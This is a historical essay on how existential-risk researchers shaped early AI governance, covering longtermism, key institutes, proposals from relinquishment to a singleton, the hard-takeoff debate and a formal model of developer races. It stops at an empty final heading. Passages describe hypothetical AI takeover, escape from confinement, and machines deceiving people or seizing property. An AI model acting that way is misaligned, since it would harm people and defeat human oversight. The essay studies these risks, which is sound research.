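# How existential-risk researchers came to AI governance and shaped its early agenda

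## What AI governance is, and who the existential-risk specialists were

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and also the study of them. It includes statutes, regulators, treaties between states, and a company's internal rules on when to release a model. Some of the first people to treat it as its own field came to it because they worried about human extinction and the very long-term future, and thought AI might determine both. Existential-risk specialists are the researchers, funders and advocates who work on AI mainly because of these concerns.

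### Governance, safety and ethics

In *AI Governance* (2018), Allan Dafoe, who then taught the international politics of AI at Oxford, defined the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". By "advanced" he meant substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than the systems of 2018. He focused on extreme risks because his stated audience was scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritized extreme stakes.

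Two years later, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the specialists' work, gave a broader definition in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. He counted as AI governance the "local and global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions (not just governments)" that affect how AI turns out for society. This definition does not require the AI to be advanced or the outcome to be good. A city council's ban on police use of face recognition is AI governance in Muehlhauser's sense, but in Dafoe's sense only if the ban bears on the transition to far more powerful systems. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, separated a descriptive meaning (the processes by which people make and carry out decisions) from a normative one (a good set of such processes), and his chapter *AI Governance* in the Oxford handbook on the subject keeps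 both.

How much credit the specialists can claim depends heavily on how the field is defined. They made up a large part of it in 2018 under the narrow definition, which also makes it easy to accept Dafoe's complaint that scholarly attention was "negligible". Under the wide definition, they were a small part of what Muehlhauser called a large tent. He thought relatively few people in it shared his foundation's interest in transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. He found this understandable because the subject is speculative and lies beyond most actors' planning horizon.

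Dafoe distinguished AI governance from the neighbouring field of AI safety. Safety researchers study how to build AI that does what people intend, while governance researchers study the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. For example, safety researchers might develop a method for making a system accept shutdown, and governance researchers might study whether a company has the time and motive to apply that method when a rival is about to release first.

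The boundary with AI ethics is less clear. Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace AI ethics to older traditions such as computing ethics and robot ethics, and name autonomous weapons, job losses and algorithmic bias among the concerns that drove it from the 2000s to 2020. Its researchers concentrate on discrimination, transparency and unequal power. The extreme-risk community shares some of those concerns but focuses on catastrophes, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or systems that escape control. Campos and Schiff warn that this contrast misdescribes many individuals. The mission statement in *About the Institute*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, supports their point by putting safety and governance on the same agenda as voter profiling and face recognition. Ethicists also propose laws and institutions, so much of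 their work is AI governance in Muehlhauser's sense. The two communities differ mostly over which harms to put first, and Dafoe thought it unhelpful to frame them as opponents when the research they need overlaps so much.

### The longtermist argument

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent worldwide tyranny would therefore qualify even if everyone survived, but a horrific world war would not if humanity recovered from it. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even extinction counts only if it comes early, because the heat death of the universe will end humanity anyway.

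Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It spread through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose causes, donations and careers. Campos and Schiff trace the movement's name to a group of Oxford academics in 2011. The philosopher Toby Ord was one of the founders. According to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the movement's first concern was poverty in the developing world. It took up the long-run future as AI and other technologies advanced.

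In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend a stronger claim, that in many situations the effect on the long-run future is the most important feature of what we do. They begin by supposing that humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. Survival would mean 10¹⁷ people over those ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. That is over 10,000 times the number alive today, without counting any settlement of space.

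The expected number of future people depends heavily on the 0.1% figure. The three philosophers defend it by saying that it would be hubristic to be more than 99.9% confident of an earlier end. If the chance were one in a billion, the same scenario would add only 100 million expected people. David Thorstad has argued that the Earth's habitable span does not by itself show that the expected number is very large. Hayden Wilkinson notes this argument in *How to neglect the long term*, but finds a reply by Richard Yetter Chappell persuasive.

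The argument also needs the moral premise that when something happens makes no difference to how much it matters. Greaves and colleagues write that if you could spare either one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years, you should spare the two. Even a tiny discount on later goods would defeat the conclusion. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Stefan Riedener calculates that if each year of delay reduces a good's importance by 0.01 per cent, our interests outweigh those of people a million years away by more than 10⁴³ to one. He still rejects such discounting. If the universe froze tonight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, he suggests, you would have no less reason to buy a present for your partner's next birthday. His own objection is that we cannot genuinely appreciate lives so unlike ours, so caring about those people as much as our contemporaries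 would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful.

Another dispute concerns people who will exist only if humanity survives. On a person-affecting view, we have moral reason to improve people's lives but not to create new people with good lives, so the loss of future generations wrongs nobody. Greaves and colleagues concede that extinction "would not be so bad" on such a view, but they argue that work on AI would still matter. Very capable systems might come to make decisions for governments and could copy themselves indefinitely, so the values people give them now would shape the lives of whoever exists later. The person-affecting objection therefore removes most of the case for work on asteroids but leaves much of the case for work on AI, which helps explain why AI ranks so high among longtermist causes.

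Greaves and colleagues agree that it is unclear whether most actions can predictably affect the far future, but they point to what they call persistent states, such as extinction, which tend to last once the world enters them. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system could cut this century's risk of an extinction-level impact from one in a million to one in two million. Assuming 100 trillion future people, that would save 50 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $400 each. For AI, they suppose that £1 billion of grants lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001%. A £10,000 gift would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with about four if the money went to the best charities working on present human needs.

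The 0.001% is a supposition, however, and funders of AI work found it harder to tell what would help. Muehlhauser admitted that for many policy goals, his foundation did not know whether reaching them would do good or harm in the long run.

An act can do the most good without being morally required. You need not ruin your clothes to fetch a child's football from a pond, but you must wade in if the child is drowning. Greaves and colleagues think that preventing extinction resembles the drowning case, because it brings an enormous benefit and requires comparatively little sacrifice. Critics question whether tiny chances of benefit to trillions of people can be added up until they outweigh a grave harm to someone alive now. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism is for this reason less robust across moral theories than its defenders claim. Riedener also disputes strong longtermism, but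 he accepts that we should probably do much more for the far future than we do, and this weaker claim is enough to lead someone to work on AI governance.

People can also reach the same career without longtermism. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, makes its public case without appealing to future generations. It argues that companies are on course to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone can align it with human values, and that the default result is extinction.

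### The organisations

MIRI is the oldest of the specialists' organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that giving such a system humane values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned to that problem. Campos and Schiff date the change to 2005. MIRI says it took its present name in 2013, though *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) gives 2012. Its research was technical for most of its history. In 2023 it shifted much of its effort to warning the public, and in 2024 it started a programme on technical AI governance. It now wants AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem.

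Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 (not 2003, as Campos and Schiff say), initially for three years. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, funded it. According to Ough, the small staff worked at first mainly on the ethics of human enhancement and moved towards AI in the early 2010s. Bostrom was writing a book on catastrophic risks, and one chapter grew until it became the whole book. It was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence* and became a bestseller.

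Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. The institute blames "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The university said only that it regularly reviews how best to organise research and had decided to close the institute. Bostrom says he heard that Oxford lacked the capacity to manage it. Ough found fault on both sides. FHI staff counted 308 emails about paying one small grant. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former colleague, wrote that being uncooperative constantly hurt FHI, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its scheme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom's management.

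In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. He says the university denied any link between the email and the closure. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started FHI's troubles, though it may have affected the institute's standing at the end. The faculty's view is hard to establish because its chair declined to speak to Ough.

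In 2012, the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Tallinn gave the founding donation, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. The centre studies biological and environmental dangers as well as AI. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, according to its *Our history*. It set out to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, and from the start it tended to work through conferences, grants and open letters.

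The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, is the only one of the five that focused solely on AI governance from the start. Dafoe founded it within FHI in 2018 as the successor to research groups at Yale (2016) and Oxford (2017). It left the university in 2021, so it was already independent when Oxford closed FHI. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Dafoe had the opportunity to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as a university centre depended on his Oxford post. Independence was also likely to mean less paperwork, and most of GovAI's members already worked outside Oxford. One reader immediately objected that a DeepMind employee should not help lead a centre that studies the regulation of companies like DeepMind. When GovAI relaunched, Ben Garfinkel ran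 it as acting director and Dafoe advised as president.

### Writing, paid work and action

Founding dates are a poor guide to when AI governance began to receive attention, because attention can mean people writing about the subject, people working on it for a living, or governments and companies acting on it. These began years apart, so a history that starts with a philosopher's paper and one that starts with a statute may both be accurate.

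Writing needs the least money and tends to come first. Bostrom defined existential risk three years before he had an institute. Paid work can start well after an organisation opens. By the dates in CSER's *About us*, its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, three years after the centre was founded. Volunteers ran the Future of Life Institute at first, according to its own *About us*. Not all paid work was on AI, let alone on governing it. MIRI's researchers worked on alignment and FHI's early staff on human enhancement, so counting specialists' salaries in the 2000s would greatly exaggerate the effort that went into AI governance. In its report for 2018, GovAI still described the field as "in its infancy".

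Of these, action by governments and companies is the hardest to put a date on, because officials show interest long before they commit to anything. Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, quoted Ord in his 2021 address to the UN General Assembly. The speech is evidence that the specialists' ideas had reached a head of government, but government action can be dated only from a law, a budget or a new public body, and company action only from a rule that binds the company's own developers.

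## Early proposals for governing superintelligent machines, 2000 to 2013

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any person at intellectual work would also outdo people at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and thought it would turn out well only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it. As Burden and colleagues recount, Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the human race might die out if nobody could prevent or confine such an event. Because someone would have to do this, the worry raised policy questions about who would stop the research, by what authority, and what would happen in countries that refused.

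From 2000 onwards, a handful of people published proposals for governing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at all important intellectual tasks. Several of them discussed it alongside engineered diseases and nanotechnology, the construction of devices atom by atom. Few worked for the organisations described above, so the early policy ideas did not all come from existential-risk specialists. Bill Joy was a software engineer, James Hughes taught public policy, Richard Posner was a judge and John McGinnis was a law professor.

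### Giving up dangerous research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves. He thought intelligent robots could exist by 2030. He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which treaties later extended to other countries. Under his proposal, inspectors would verify compliance, and scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

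The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped alert Joy to these dangers, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that banning a whole field would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. He also argued that there was no single nanotechnology programme to close, because many separate projects with different aims were making things smaller. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, backed by regulators and police surveillance. Nanotechnologists, for example, would agree not to build anything that could replicate in the natural environment.

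But Kurzweil's examples were all from nanotechnology, and he offered no comparable rule for AI. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), the most thorough inventory of the period's ideas, records that he elsewhere thought such measures might not be enough for AI. He thought the best hope was to foster good values in society so that the machines would reflect them.

Hughes (2007) attacked Joy's precedent in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*. He wrote that after the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union and other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programmes. A complete ban would also have stopped the research on vaccines and detectors that countries need when somebody cheats.

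McGinnis (2010) argued in *Accelerating AI* that a ban on AI would be even harder to enforce. Building a nuclear bomb takes large facilities, but AI research "can be done in a garage". He expected many scientists to refuse Joy's oath and many governments to forbid their scientists to keep it. Even a willing scientist could not tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI.

The garage argument now looks weak for the most capable systems. According to Burden and colleagues, the computation used to train leading models doubled about every two years until 2012 and then began to double within months. Work on that scale is expensive and hard to hide. Gwern Branwen had already pointed out in this period that progress in computing depends on a small number of costly chip factories, which governments could easily regulate. Anthony Berglas went further, proposing to outlaw more powerful processors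 and destroy existing ones, though he later decided that this could not work. Sotala and Yampolskiy report both ideas but dismiss relinquishment in general, because they know of no case in which humanity has permanently given up a technology with so many uses.

### Changing the order of arrival

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom agreed that nobody could reliably ban a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals might work well enough despite some violations, but a single breach of a ban on a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how quickly technologies arrived and in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, and called this policy differential technological development. In biology, that would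 mean promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying the spread of biological weapons.

When Bostrom applied the principle to AI in 2002, he concluded that superintelligence should come early. He argued that its dangers were ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what", and that once it existed it could advise governments and help them build defences against nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, it would do little to make superintelligence safer. Later writers applied the principle within AI, arguing that safety research should outpace capability research. This version gives a reason to hold capability back, which is close to the opposite of Bostrom's advice.

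That reversal supports Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection that we do not know which kinds of progress to accelerate. Early work on AI might be dangerous because nobody has yet solved the safety problems, or it might be safer than later work because primitive hardware would keep progress slow. A government that adopted the principle might still not know whether to subsidise AI research or tax it.

Bostrom also saw that national laws would achieve little if less scrupulous countries went ahead. He called for an international framework to share the cost of reducing existential risks, but doubted that every country could be brought into it. He accepted pre-emptive force as a last resort. In his example, a country refuses to control a nanotechnology that others could soon use to destroy the biosphere. If persuasion failed, he argued, other states would be justified in attacking the country, using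 no more force than necessary and perhaps compensating its people afterwards. He did not apply this example to AI. Pre-emptive force would be harder to justify there, because an attacker would have to know that a particular research project was about to cause a catastrophe.

A more general answer to the problem of holdouts was the "singleton". Bostrom (2005) defined it in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation. It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Any of these could end arms races, because nobody would be outside its control. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. A group with a decisive lead in AI might create one by stopping others from catching up.

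A bad singleton would do enormous harm. People can leave a badly governed country, and its neighbours can outcompete it or show its citizens a better way to live. Bostrom warned that these protections disappear when there is only one government. His definition of existential risk includes permanent tyranny, so a singleton might cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. He used the concept of a singleton to compare possible futures and gave no procedure for setting up a good singleton.

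### Agencies, review boards and grants

Hughes proposed a system closer to ordinary government, in which transnational agencies could verify that countries were following technology agreements, and those that were not would face real sanctions. He found that, apart from intellectual property protection, no international rules covered computers with the potential for "self-willed intelligence". His nearest model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United Nations created in 1957 to oversee civilian nuclear power and which later also investigated suspected weapons programmes. Such an agency looks for misuse of a technology while letting people keep its benefits.

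But the history Hughes told gives as much reason for doubt as for hope. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections of nuclear sites at any time and place. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and in 2001 the Bush administration withdrew from talks on adding them. (Hughes wrongly says that it left the convention itself.) States objected that inspections would expose commercial secrets and defence research. Both objections apply to AI, and inspectors of AI laboratories would also need to know how to recognise a dangerous program.

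Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called in 2005 for international regulation to ensure that intelligent machines value the long-term well-being of humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that he gave little detail. Unlike Joy's rule, which would have governed whether anyone built such machines, Hibbard's would have governed their values. It therefore depended on a method for giving a machine those values and checking that it had them, which nobody had.

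In a 2004 book on catastrophes, Posner thought that dedicated efforts on AI could wait, but that people should gather information in the meantime. For dangerous science in general, he proposed a federal board to review research projects and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Gathering information takes few resources and is useful whether AI is near or far off. But someone must decide when to stop waiting, and Posner's advice makes sense only if the evidence arrives well before the danger.

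Sotala and Yampolskiy thought Grant Wilson's plan was perhaps the most detailed. Wilson proposed a new treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, member states would have to regulate it or even prohibit it temporarily. He also proposed ethical oversight of researchers and a mechanism to oversee scientific publications. If the experts could agree, the treaty would supply the trigger that Posner's advice lacked.

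McGinnis rejected regulation and wanted the American government to fund "friendly" AI, meaning AI that would not use its autonomy to harm people. He thought even a prize would be hard to design, because officials could neither write clear requirements for friendly AI nor define the finished product. Grants would avoid this problem because panels of computer and cognitive scientists could judge each project on its merits, as expert panels do for medical research. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. If friendly AI stayed ahead of other kinds, it could help contain them. McGinnis also expected AI to help governments foresee the effects of new technologies.

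McGinnis was confident partly because he thought the main danger was indifference to human welfare, which he considered easier to cure than malice. He thought programmers could make a machine weigh human values in its decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy show why this may be difficult. A machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to provide. The grants in McGinnis's plan were also meant to advance AI, so if the safety work failed, the government would have funded research that brought the danger closer.

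### Why so few people worked on it

None of these proposals had a visible effect on governments at the time. Hughes wrote that Joy's appeal had little influence on policy, although it strengthened popular movements against biotechnology and nanotechnology. In 2002 Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks, and in 2010 McGinnis observed that AI had not featured much in legal scholarship. The one article McGinnis singled out, from 1992, was about whether a machine could serve as a trustee.

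Money was also short. Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that only a small portion of the more than £70 million James Martin gave Oxford in 2005 went to the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom at first hired three researchers on temporary contracts, and looked for people willing to work in a field with no clear method. Young academics who needed to build a career had good reason to choose other work.

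The subject also lacked respectability. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of people who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits, and Yudkowsky had no academic position. According to Burden and colleagues, Martin Rees, who later helped found the Cambridge centre, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on unlikely futures. Daniel Dennett called worry about AI an "imprudent pastime" that distracted from more immediate threats.

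In 2008 and 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main professional society for AI researchers, held a presidential panel on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then the society's president, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell, and most of its members were AI researchers. By Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, the panel was sceptical overall about catastrophic risk but thought more research would be valuable. The members knew existing systems better than the people warning about the risk did, but they were also judging their own profession, and their knowledge of those systems did not necessarily make them good at forecasting what AI would be like decades later.

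Sotala and Yampolskiy argue more generally that experts disagreed so widely on when human-level AI would arrive that nobody could be confident it was either near or far off. They compare the risk with that of a civilisation-threatening asteroid, which scientists think worth studying although even a high estimate puts the chance at about 0.1% in a century. Their argument supports a research programme of the kind the panel recommended, but does not by itself support a treaty.

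### The inventory of 2013

Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville first issued their survey as a report in 2013. The journal version is dated 2015, but they had no time to take Bostrom's 2014 book into account, so it describes the field before that book appeared. The survey has more than 300 references, but the field may still have been very small. At least 33 of the references are by four men (Ben Goertzel, Robin Hanson, Hibbard and Yudkowsky), and many of these are blog posts or papers on personal websites.

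Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would match or exceed humans across a wide range of tasks. They sorted the proposals by where the control would lie:

- Societal proposals act on people and institutions. They include doing nothing, regulating research, giving it up, fitting AGI into existing law and markets, and enhancing humans so that they can keep pace.
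- External constraints restrict a machine from outside, for instance by confining it to a computer with limited access to the world or by having other AIs watch it.
- Internal constraints are part of the machine's design, such as goals that match human values, or a system built only to answer questions.

Most of what we now call AI governance falls under the first heading. Sotala and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive of regulation", though they did not know which approach would work best. They reasoned that countries had regulated many technologies successfully and that an arms race over AGI would be among the worst possible outcomes. They considered regulation among the most promising options for the medium term. For the long term, they favored two technical options, machines that learn human values and machines with human-like minds. On this view, regulation could give somebody time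 to find a safe design.

They thought regulation unlikely to come soon, because mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat and legislation tends to lag behind technology. Governments might regulate particular uses, such as high-speed share trading, without restricting basic research. Goertzel and Joel Pitt added that nobody could clearly distinguish AGI from ordinary software, which made it hard to regulate, especially when it promised large and obvious profits. Even one country outside an agreement might cause a catastrophe, and industries with money at stake would lobby over the rules. Developers who thought the danger imaginary would follow only the letter of the law.

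Goertzel and Pitt suggested that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that AGI was possible. By then, full human-level AI might arrive before any treaty could be negotiated. Their suggestion implies that the early proposals might have been worth writing even if no government read them at the time, because officials in a hurry would need existing plans.

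### The case for technical work over policy

The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, took a different view. McGinnis reports in a footnote that it thought relinquishment infeasible and seemed to want the government not to intervene. Its reasoning rested on what Yudkowsky called the default scenario, in which the first AI able to rewrite itself would improve so quickly that it would potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world", a phrase quoted by Burden and colleagues.

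If that is right, a regulator would have no chance to correct a mistake. The system's goals at the moment it pulls ahead would determine what happens next, and only its designers could set those goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy reached a similar conclusion about fitting AGI into human society. They argued that people would need trustworthy machines to enforce laws against machines cleverer than any police force. They thought it better to concentrate on design, since the right design might work even if progress was sudden.

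The argument depends on a "hard takeoff", which Sotala and Yampolskiy define as an AI gaining effective control of the world within a few years or less. They give several ways it might happen. By the time someone finds the right program, there might already be enough computers to run millions of copies at once. Machines might design faster or cleverer machines. Progress could also speed up late and without much warning, because human work is the bottleneck. Automating half of a research project can at most double its speed, but automating 99% of it could make it up to a hundred times faster.

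Critics doubted several of these steps. Drew McDermott pointed out that there were no good examples of algorithms that could be improved indefinitely. David Deutsch argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so a computer could at best speed up the testing of ideas. Francis Heylighen thought that a single machine would always lose to the combined intelligence of a society. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that an AI need not be vastly cleverer than a person to be dangerous, because it would already have a large advantage if it thought at twice human speed, or if it could copy itself and coordinate perfectly with the copies. This supports the claim that AI could be dangerous, but it does not show that one project would suddenly leave all others behind.

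J. Storrs Hall objected that an AI spending its resources only on improving itself would fall behind, because it would do better to specialise and trade for whatever else it needed, as people and companies do. Rapid improvement would then come from a community of machines. Humans might still be left behind, but no single designer would have determined the result.

Hanson, an economist, thought that AGI might make the economy double in months rather than years, but he saw this mainly as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution. He thought it most important that the machines obey the law and respect property, whatever their goals. Humans could then, in his view, live like pensioners, who keep their savings even though younger people could band together and take them.

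Sotala and Yampolskiy answer Hanson with the example of horses. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because the wage at which they could compete with engines no longer covered the cost of their feed. Hanson points out that humans, unlike horses, own property, but clever machines might trick people into selling it or decide that they had no need to respect it. His plan requires machines that keep obeying laws when they are strong enough to break them. Building such machines is itself a design problem, so the technical researchers had the stronger argument on this point.

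Their case against policy is weaker, even if a hard takeoff is likely. A safe design helps only if the project that gets ahead uses it, and an institute in California could not compel anyone to use it. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves insist that it is not enough for some AGIs to be safe. They suggest that review boards and public funding could help safety research stay ahead, and both are policy measures that would have to be in place before the takeoff.

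Technical work also cannot avoid the question of whose values the machine should have. Bostrom had warned in 2002 that a small group in control of the first superintelligence might choose its goals and rule the world by them. Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning that the machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Burden and colleagues point out that he left open how much agreement this would require. The institute had taken on the constitutional question of how far a majority may bind everyone else as part of a design problem.

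If progress is gradual instead, laws have time to work and be corrected, but there will probably also be many developers. Sotala and Yampolskiy feared that the machines least burdened by goals such as respecting human values would then outcompete the rest, so a careful team could lose to a careless one even if its design was good.

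## The race between developers as the organising problem

A careful team that expects to lose to a careless one has a reason to drop some of its own precautions. Suppose two laboratories are equally good at building powerful AI and both want to finish first. If both take every precaution, each has an even chance of winning and nobody causes a disaster. But either could ensure it wins by dropping one small precaution. Its rival can then drop two, and so on until neither has any left. Both would prefer that neither had dropped any precautions, but neither can bring that about alone.

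Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Its severity depends on how many competitors there are, how much they distrust one another, what they can see of each other's progress, and whether an agreement between them would hold. Political scientists had studied such questions for decades in the case of nuclear weapons. Dafoe gave races a prominent place in his 2018 research agenda.

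### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Some opponents of the early proposals for regulation pointed to failed attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) examined how far that comparison holds. He and Stuart Armstrong developed the argument in an extended abstract in 2011.

Shulman and Armstrong worried mainly about the pace of research once machines did it, rather than about automated weapons. A country whose drones are slightly worse than its rival's can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But if a government automates research six months before its rival, and its machines work twenty times as fast as human researchers, it will make ten years of ordinary progress before the rival automates research too. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap of many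 technological generations might let the leader safely disarm even nuclear-armed rivals. Leads of six months or more are also common. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union needed extensive espionage to come second so soon.

The other big difference is that AI might be dangerous to develop, even if nobody uses it as a weapon. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their calculations made this look extremely improbable. Their decision to go ahead is therefore weak evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a substantial risk of extinction. An AI disaster would harm everyone, while the winner would keep most of the benefits of coming first. Shulman and Armstrong added that the powers with the most optimistic or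 cavalier view of the risk would be more likely to take the lead. A developer that misjudged the danger could therefore win even if most others judged it sensibly.

For these reasons, they thought states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. Most states can tolerate one more nuclear power, because deterrence and their allies protect them. But a single project that set off an intelligence explosion would expose every state to an accident or to domination by the winner.

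A treaty would also be harder to negotiate and enforce. Governments would not want to restrict AI's large everyday benefits. Shulman and Armstrong, like McGinnis, thought AI research was easier to hide than work on nuclear weapons, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout each country. Other states can punish a country after it breaks a nuclear treaty, but a country that had secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that whoever gained a decisive advantage from early AI could enforce safety rules on everyone else. Somebody would first have to win the race safely, and this solution carries the same risk of permanent tyranny as Bostrom's singleton.

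The scale of modern AI training has weakened the point about secrecy, but inspection would still be intrusive. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to pry into both economic and military secrets. Their argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others.

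James Fearon, in the same collection, disputes the idea of a decisive lead. He doubts that AI would allow a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender can use decoys and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker cannot rehearse the strike under real conditions. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a decisive lead could drive a race even if Fearon is right.

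### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the argument into mathematical form in an eight-page report for the Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum called µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
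- The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by d. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without letting the second team overtake. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level just below s − d. It would then succeed with probability s − d, so overtaking is worth s − d to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the second team. It has no reason to overtake as long as

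s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ d/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level s = d/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or total safety if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2 and causes a disaster 80% of the time. Halving the enmity doubles its safety level to 0.4 and cuts the risk to 60%. If the top two teams are tied, disaster is certain at any enmity above zero, as with the two equal laboratories.

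Now suppose that capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that enmity is 1, so the leader's safety level equals its lead. Two teams placed at random in that range divide it into three stretches with an average length of 1/3, so the average lead is 1/3 and the average risk of disaster is 2/3. Five teams divide it into six stretches, so the average lead falls to 1/6 and the risk rises to 5/6. The risk rises because extra teams make it more likely that one is close behind the leader, even though no team has become less competent or more hostile.

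Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams would usually help, as would building trust between them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, supports the conclusion about merging by showing that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure capability on the same scale as safety. The value of µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead, the same two teams would run a risk of 42%.

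### Why more information can raise the risk

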